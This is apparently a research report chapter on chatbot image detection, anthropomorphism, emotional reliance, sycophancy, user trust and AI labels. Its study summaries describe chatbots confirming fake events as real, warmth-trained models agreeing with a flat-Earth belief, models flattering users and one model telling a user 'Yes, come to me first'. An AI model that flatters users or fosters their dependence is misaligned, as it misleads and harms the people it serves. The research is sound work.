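A valid mark is strong evidence that a particular tool made or edited the image, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that the image is real. Neither kind of mark shows whether claims about the image are true, so a genuine photograph with a valid signed record can still have a false caption.

Anyone with suitable software can check a signed record, but detecting a watermark usually requires a tool from the company that made the watermark. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to include provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free public detection tools. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that in October Gemini's images no longer had a visible watermark but kept an invisible one. A voter who sees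 such an image gets no warning unless the voter or the platform showing it runs the right check.

### Asking a chatbot whether an image is real

Many people will ask a chatbot whether an image or video is real. The Brennan Center gave its fake election images, audio and video back to the chatbots, and most of them misjudged the fakes, even when they had made the images themselves. The tests continued after the California law took effect. As Ahmed (2026) explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, the law requires digital labels in generated images, but most chatbots don't look for them. This failure should be among the easier ones to fix, because a chatbot could run a detector for the labels instead of guessing from the picture's appearance.

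NewsGuard made 20 videos of false claims with Sora and showed them to three chatbots. According to The Decoder, Grok failed to identify 95% as generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) reports that these failures involved videos without watermarks, and that the chatbots sometimes confirmed the invented events as real.

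Those percentages measure only missed fakes. Gemini may have been better at detecting generated video, or it may have been more likely to label any video fake. The table of false alarms above shows how much that difference matters. Testers would have to include genuine footage to find out which explanation is right.

A chatbot can also reach the right answer without recognizing anything in the image. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that chatbots gave wrong answers about several fake images in 2026. Grok and one Gemini model debunked some of them, but did so by citing Full Fact's articles once these were online. As with new false claims in text, there may be no fact-check to cite in the first hours, when a fake like the Pentagon photograph does its damage.

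OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection matters more because a chatbot that receives only a link may never examine the image, so a wrong answer could reflect a failed search or a misleading post. But users paste links too, so an assessment of ordinary use would have to test both links and files.

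## Measuring human-like behaviour and emotional reliance

A chatbot can influence people through its manner as well as through the claims and images it produces. Someone whose chatbot says it missed them may start to treat it as a friend, confide in it more and see less of other people. OpenAI raised this concern in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model that could hold spoken conversations. In early testing, some users talked to the model as if they shared a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI suggested that these relationships might help lonely people but might also reduce their need for human contact. The report described this risk but did not score it.

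Measurements since then cover three different things:

- *Behaviour* is what the model does, such as writing "I feel", describing a childhood or expressing affection.
- *Perception* is what the user makes of it. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human.
- *Consequences* are what happens to the user afterwards. The main worry is emotional reliance, which is dependence on a model for emotional support to a degree that may displace other relationships or harm wellbeing.

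People can perceive human qualities in a model even when it doesn't claim to have them. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The system prompt barred the model from claiming a body or emotions, yet 75% of participants rated it as conscious on a five-point scale.

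That figure probably overstates what people believed, because asking them directly about consciousness may suggest the idea. When the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, and 22.5% mentioned how fast the chatbot replied.

### Scoring descriptions by their pronouns

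One way to avoid leading questions is to look at how people write about a chatbot. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, use the fact that English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Their method has four steps:

1. A program finds each sentence that mentions the system and replaces the mention with a blank.
2. A language model trained to fill in missing words gives every possible word a probability.
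3. The program adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns (*P*<sub>human</sub>) and, separately, those of the non-human pronouns (*P*<sub>non-human</sub>).
4. It calculates a score for each sentence and averages the scores.

**score = ln(*P*<sub>human</sub> / *P*<sub>non-human</sub>)**

A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as the other kind.

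For the sentence "The system must decide whether to admit the job", if the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. For "Microsoft is building the system into its products", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives ln 0.05, or about −3.0. The average is about −0.95, so on the whole the two sentences describe the system as a thing.

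Two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to score above average. Cheng and colleagues then scored about 600,000 research abstracts and found that anthropomorphic wording had increased since 2007. News headlines about the research had more of it than the abstracts.

The score describes only wording, and someone may write "the system decides" out of habit without believing that it has a mind. The score is more useful in an experiment, where researchers can compare how two randomly assigned groups describe the chatbots they used.

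### Counting behaviours in simulated conversations

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured the model's side of the conversation. Its test, AnthroBench, counts 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states such as emotions, and relationship-building, such as empathy and validation.

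1. *Write openings.* The researchers wrote 120 casual prompts, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A model adapted each to eight scenarios covering friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, which made 960 opening messages.
2. *Simulate the user.* Gemini 1.5 Pro played a user and exchanged five rounds of messages with the model under test. This produced 4,800 replies per model.
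3. *Label the replies.* Three judge models from different companies checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted if two of the three found it. A program counted first-person pronouns, the fourteenth.
4. *Report a profile.* The result is the frequency of each behaviour, with no single overall score.

The four models tested, all from 2024, showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. In every model, more than half of replies validated the user's feelings or used first-person pronouns, and no other behaviour was that common in all four. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in the friendship and life-coaching scenarios.

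For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with only one reply would miss many of them. But this doesn't show that models become more human-like as a conversation goes on, because four of the five replies in each dialogue come after the first. Even a behaviour with a constant 20% chance of appearing in each reply would first appear after the opening reply in about 70% of the dialogues that contained it.

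To check that the behaviours affect how people perceive a model, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,101 participants to chat with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first prompted to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. Participants rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. According to AnthroScore, the typical written description of the first version was four times as likely to treat it as human as to treat it as a thing, compared with three times for the second.

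This is good evidence that the behaviours, taken together, make a chatbot seem more human. But the two versions were deliberately very different, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice the much smaller differences between commercial models. It also can't show which of the 14 behaviours caused the effect.

### Human-like design and trust

A common worry is that people will trust a chatbot more if it seems human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. They varied the chatbot's design (a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times) separately from its sociability (warmth, empathy and follow-up questions).

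The version with both sets of features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version with neither. People also wrote more to it, by about 0.25 standard deviations. But they didn't trust it more. In a game where participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, the two groups gave almost the same amount, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

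Results by country are less certain because each version had only about 100 users per country. The increase in perceived human-likeness was statistically clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians reported more trust in the more human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the human-like design but no added warmth. These comparisons were exploratory, so they support repeating such tests in several countries more than they support designing a different chatbot for each.

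The trust result applies to a few minutes of small talk and may not hold for someone who is seeking medical advice or has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year. A later section covers trust in factual answers.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Emotional reliance takes time to develop, so measuring it requires longer studies. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, such as what the person was grateful for; non-personal topics, such as the history of technology; or anything the person liked).

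The table gives differences at the end of the trial after adjustment for starting scores and daily time spent with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics against free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

These effects are all small, and some are unexpected. A human-sounding voice was associated with slightly less dependence than text, and personal conversations with less dependence than open-ended ones. People also disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing is more private than talking.

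Adjusting for time spent may make the voice versions look less harmful than they are. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the voice probably kept them talking longer. If longer use is harmful, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out the harm a voice causes by making conversations longer.

Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. The researchers didn't randomly assign how much time people spent, so this doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, though many have read it that way. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for someone who became lonelier and chatted more after a relationship ended in the second week. Cause and effect could also run both ways, with loneliness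 leading to chatbot use and chatbot use replacing time with friends. Researchers could measure the second effect by randomly assigning some people a lower daily limit.

Across the whole trial, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season.

Two other studies each fill one of these gaps but have their own weaknesses. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming. However, a trial of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

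*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year. It links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. A year is a far more realistic period, but only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to use the service. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left.

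### Varying how hard a model seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a larger trial that isolated the model's friendliness. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in a single number, λ:

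***h*′ = *h* + λ*v***

Here *h* is the set of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and *v* is a direction in those numbers that the researchers trained to produce relationship-seeking replies. At λ = 1 the model was warm, claimed experiences of its own and expressed interest in building a relationship. At λ = −1 it was formal and distant, and at λ = 0 it was unchanged. Users can't easily override a setting like this through conversation, though they can sometimes override a system prompt that way.

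The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood by it (0 to 100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| How helpful the model was (0 to 100) | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero |
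| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, interval −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10 |

People enjoyed the friendlier models more and grew more attached to them, but were no better or worse off after a month. The friendlier models were 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations may therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly manner in the long run.

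Attachment and appeal peaked when models were moderately relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and dropped at the most intense setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to about λ = 0.28. By their measure, models had become more relationship-seeking every year since 2023.

They also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people liked the model less over time but felt sadder when conversations ended. "Dependency" is a strong word for a pattern in survey ratings. Each rating could rise or fall, giving four combinations, so chance alone would put many people in this group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

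Everyone in the main trial used a chatbot, so the null result for health means that friendliness made no difference. It doesn't show whether using a chatbot affects health. Kirk and colleagues had a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomly assign people to this group or the main trial. Within the main trial, people assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group did about as well as the single-conversation group, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm.

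### Warmth and wrong answers

A friendly manner could also do harm by making a model less accurate. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and a model that learns a warm style from human writing might learn this habit too. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this idea on five models, including GPT-4o.

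1. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. They rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style, with the aim of keeping the content the same.
3. They trained each model further on the rewritten replies.
4. They put the same factual questions to the original and warm versions and compared the error rates.

The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall estimated increase is 7.4 points, and the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

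The gap between the original and warm models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. A standard test without personal remarks would therefore underestimate the problem for the users who may most need a correct answer.

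The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points. That is well above the overall estimate, and most of the range is also above the averages for sad or mistaken users. The 7.4-point figure is a better guide to how warmth training affected answers to ordinary questions.

Warmth seems to be the cause of the higher error rates. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. The warm versions gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates to 7.0 points.

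Developers can also make a model warmer with a system prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried this on two models and found smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy. Errors still rose by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

These results don't rule out a model that is both warm and accurate. The training examples taught only style, and a developer could add examples in which a kind reply corrects the user. But the experiments show that a developer who changes a model's personality should retest its accuracy, including on questions from users who are upset or mistaken.

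### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. It also affects advice on personal matters, where there may be no correct answer to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

A 2025 version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues describes one test that used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, the community had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

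The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one willing to challenge them. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering model considered themselves more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends, by about 0.5 points. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

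The researchers compared two modified models and had no group that thought about the conflict alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from the challenging model making people more doubtful or conciliatory. The participants also described their own conflicts, so nobody could check who was at fault, and some may have been right to stand firm. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

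The preference for the flattering model is a problem for developers, whichever model caused the gap. Training on users' ratings will reward flattery, so satisfaction scores can rise while the advice gets worse.

### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI began publishing a score for emotional reliance in October 2025. The test, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives a model difficult conversations, and another model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The score is the share of replies that follow the rules. The 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507, and the 3 October version scored 0.976.

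The share of replies that broke the rules therefore fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the first figure doesn't mean that half of all emotional conversations in August went wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 were as hard as those in the test, the same rates would imply about 5 bad replies per 10,000 conversations before the update and about 0.2 after it.

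Choosing cases that a model fails also guarantees it a low score, and a later model could improve more on those cases than on new ones. More broadly, OpenAI claims that the October update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, compared with the 95% reduction in this test. The score also measures only the model's behaviour, not whether any user became less dependent.

OpenAI has kept using the test, and its report on GPT-5.1 the following month included it among the standard safety evaluations. Outsiders can't rerun it without the conversations, but public tests of similar behaviour now exist. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four invented adults, including a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. Over as many as 12 rounds, the simulated user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a substitute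 for other people. In a control condition, the user does none of these things.

A judge model scores each reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user's attachment. When one simulated user relied on Grok 4.1 Fast for decisions, it replied, "Yes, come to me first", which scored 3. Across 800 conversations with eight models, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok, with GPT-5 at 0.40 and Gemini 3 Flash at 0.82.

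The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which might have favoured models from its own company, but GPT-5.2 ranked the eight models almost identically. However, the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest with Claude as judge and only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2, because Claude gave a score of 0 to 52% of replies and GPT-5.2 to 9%. In 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, the two judges' scores also led to different results on whether pressure from the user had a statistically clear effect.

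The test is deliberately hard, because the simulated user keeps pushing even when the model resists. But it lasts only 12 rounds, whereas the court cases that Singh and colleagues cite, in which families blame chatbots for the suicides of two teenagers, involved months of daily use. A model that resists throughout the test might still give in during much longer use.

### The case for human-like design

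In the ten-country survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more human-like system than the one they had just used. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts, describes people who turned to a chatbot to vent safely, organize their thoughts or have company when they were lonely. These accounts show that some people find chatbots comforting, but people who got nothing from one may be less likely to write about it.

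The trials give some evidence that chatbots can comfort people in the short term. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, although the benefit shrank over the month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider research on companion chatbots as mixed, with some studies finding more loneliness, some less and others no measurable effect.

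Human-like conversation can also make a system easier to use. People already know how to ask a question, say they didn't understand and ask again. Peter, West and Riemer (2025), in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, expect this to make legal and health information more accessible and to make possible AI tutors that question students about their reasoning. They also want developers to publish a rating of how human-like their systems are, because the same qualities could help sell products or spread falsehoods.

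A friendly manner might also encourage people to seek help. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with the relationship-seeking models, by 2.5 points out of 100. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are depressed has taken a first step, and a good reply could direct them to a doctor. But they might feel they had now dealt with the problem, or regret giving a company such private information. To find out whether human-like design helps, a trial would have to count how many people went on to contact a doctor, a counsellor or a friend.

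Making chatbots cold would have drawbacks too. At the end of the four weeks, participants could say goodbye to their model. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the neutral voice failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages and the engaging voice in about 8%. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, those using the neutral voice also tended to spend less time with other people than those using text.

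## User trust, overreliance and the effect of labels

How much harm a wrong answer does depends partly on what the user does with it. A voter who reads the wrong closing time for a polling place and then checks the county's website loses a minute, while one who takes the chatbot's word for it may find the doors locked. To assess the risk, researchers have to keep three things apart:

- *Stated trust* is what people say about a model in a survey.
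- *Reliance* is what they do with an answer, such as accepting, checking or ignoring it.
- *Warranted trust* is the trust a model deserves, which depends on how often it is right about that kind of question.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinize chatbot answers, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. It notes that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the accuracy of the advice. Stated trust can be a poor guide to reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people, frequent users of language models gave the model better ratings on all three of the study's scales but did not clearly differ in how they relied on its advice.

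### Weight of advice

Experiments on reliance often ask for an answer, show the model's advice and then ask again. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the person moved:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

Suppose someone guesses that 40% of a city's adults voted, a chatbot estimates 60%, and the person settles on 55%. The weight given to the advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it fully would give 1.

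A weight of 0.75 is neither good nor bad until we know the true figure.

| True figure | Error before advice | Error after advice | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 5 points | 1 |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0 points | 15 points | 0 |

Over many questions, the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the model usually are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, then

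**best weight = *e*<sub>person</sub>² / (*e*<sub>person</sub>² + *e*<sub>model</sub>²)**

where *e* is the typical size of each one's error (its standard deviation). A weight of 0.75 is right for someone whose errors are about 1.7 times as large as the model's. For someone as accurate as the model, the best weight is 0.5, so the same behaviour would be overreliance. Averages can also mislead, because a group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

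The formula doesn't work for yes/no questions, so researchers measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, since both rates matter. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The user gets 80 questions right, 76 by accepting the model's right answers and 4 by rejecting its wrong ones. If a warning then lowers the two acceptance rates to 85% and 60%, the user accepts 12 wrong answers instead of 16, but also rejects 8 more right answers, so the total falls to 76.

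*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three ways of making people more careful with a model's advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. Participants solved logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures. The methods reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people tell when to follow the advice. Participants also rated the highlighted version lower than the ordinary one on every scale. The study concludes that such methods can put people off the model's advice whether it is right or wrong.

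### How accurate people think a model is

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured the gap between the perceived and actual accuracy of language models. Participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's accuracy and with its internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer). People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

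Users can misjudge a model in two ways. If a user thinks its answers have an 80% chance of being right on average, but only 60% are right, the user has a calibration error of 20 percentage points. If they give the right answers an 82% chance and the wrong ones 77%, they also have a discrimination problem, because they can barely tell the two apart. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would correct the average but wouldn't help them spot mistakes.

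In a second experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded, and participants' confidence changed with the wording. They then simulated a rule that used cautious wording when the model's internal confidence was below one threshold, confident wording when it was above another, and moderate wording in between. Both gaps narrowed, but the simulation kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the rule, and no participant used a chatbot that followed it.

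*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that publicly available models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When they were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. That figure is weak evidence about today's models, but the findings about users may still apply. Users relied heavily on answers that didn't mention certainty at all, so an answer can mislead people without sounding especially confident.

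Whether an AI expresses doubt in the first person may also matter. In a 2024 experiment that *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

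### Explanations, sources and tone

A model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, so its explanations may not help users check what it says. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had 80 people judge factual claims with no help, with search results, with a model's explanation, with explanations for both sides, or with search results and an explanation together. People worked faster with an explanation than with search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Explanations for both sides reduced this overreliance but were not clearly better than search results alone. Adding search results to an explanation brought no extra benefit.

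Even when the participants judged a claim wrongly, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were more confident with search results than with a model's explanation alone, whether they were right or wrong, so overconfidence isn't unique to people using AI.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites one experiment in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even when the cited sources supported the answer poorly. Both results are plausible, since people can open a link to check an answer but may instead be reassured by the link without opening it.

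The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people across 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from a search engine. The 4% is easy to misread because it is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. Among those users, the share is roughly four in nine, though the true figure may be lower because people tend to overstate good habits.

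Conversational style can also affect reliance. *Rel-A.I* tested greetings that conveyed warmth or competence, such as "I'm happy to help!", and found that people relied 30% more on models they perceived as more competent. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a more human-like chatbot gained no extra trust. The two findings are compatible because a chatbot can seem friendly without seeming knowledgeable. A developer testing a new personality should therefore measure how often users accept its wrong answers, as well as how human it seems.

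### What the 2026 surveys measured

Surveys from 2026 give very different figures for trust in AI, mostly because they asked different people different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August | US adults who had seen AI summaries in search results | Trusting the information at least some | 58% |
| Reuters Institute, *Digital News Report* | The general public in many countries | Trusting news from AI chatbots | 20% |
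| The same | Chatbot users only | Trusting news from AI chatbots | 44% |
| Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and News Report* | People in nine countries who had used AI to answer factual questions | Trusting the answers | 75% |
| The same | All respondents in the nine countries | Being comfortable with news made entirely by AI | 12% |

The 20% figure for trust in chatbot news mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't get news from chatbots, since only about 10% of the public uses them for news each week. If 44% of those weekly users and 17% of everyone else trust chatbot news, the overall figure is 0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 20%. Press Gazette reports that only 6% of people in the UK trust chatbot answers and 4% use chatbots for news.

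People who distrust chatbots tend to avoid them, so high trust among users doesn't prove that using chatbots increased their trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half never used a chatbot, and most of them gave possible inaccuracy as a reason.

More people use AI for its speed and ease than because they trust it. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 64% of users in the nine-country survey chose speed and ease as a main reason, while 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than elsewhere. People may therefore rely on answers that they trust only moderately. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports the low figure for AI-made news from the same survey, but this is a separate issue, because someone can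 be happy to ask a chatbot about the news and still want a journalist to have written it.

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of the 5,166 American adults in Pew's August survey get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever do, 57% say they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. This figure is not an error rate, because people can't report the errors they missed and may wrongly doubt true stories. According to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026), only 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true.

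AI answers now reach people who never chose to ask a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults see such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Plainspoke reports that trust in them rose from 53% to 58% over the same year. Pew didn't test whether the summaries had become more accurate, so the rise in trust could be justified or a sign of growing overreliance.

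### What an "AI-generated" label does

Labelling a text or picture as AI-generated might make people more wary of it. It might also make them doubt something true, since AI can write accurate articles. Randomized experiments can measure both effects by showing people the same content with different labels.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some saw the message labelled as written by an expert AI model, some saw it labelled as written by a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether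 they intended to share it.

The study had only about 530 people per group, so it could have missed a difference of a point or two. The label's wording may also matter, because "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than the "AI-generated" that people usually see. Still, the result is good evidence that a label doesn't remove most of a message's effect.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about a proposed policy. Those who saw an AI label thought the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it as much as other participants did. The label's effect was smaller when researchers had first drawn attention to the use of AI in writing, so it may shrink as labels become familiar. Simon reports that 24% of people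 in the nine-country survey had seen an AI label on content in the previous week.

In earlier experiments, Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. An AI label made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People seemed to assume the label meant that AI had written the whole thing without supervision. A newsroom that labels a lightly AI-edited article may therefore lose some readers' trust for no good reason.

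*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes a common finding that AI labels make content less persuasive. The conflict with the American result may be partly due to what researchers measured. In one experiment in the review, people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written, and such judgments can differ from actual changes in opinion. But the review also describes people who were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's until they learned which was which. Labels may matter more when people are deciding whose advice to take than when they are reading an argument they can judge for themselves.

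Labels also depend on someone applying them, and a propagandist has no reason to do so.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can fabricate evidence, someone caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains from falsely dismissing genuine evidence. The tactic is older than today's image tools. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", although experts had confirmed the violence.

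*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely dismissing true scandals as misinformation, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

1. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some watched a video, and others read a text based on its transcript.
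2. The researchers randomly assigned a response from the politician. In most of the experiments, the politician either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was fake.
3. The false claim came in two versions. One stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days (*uncertainty*), and the other blamed political opponents (*rallying*).
4. Participants rated their support for the politician, their belief in the story and their trust in the media.

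Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much the false claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

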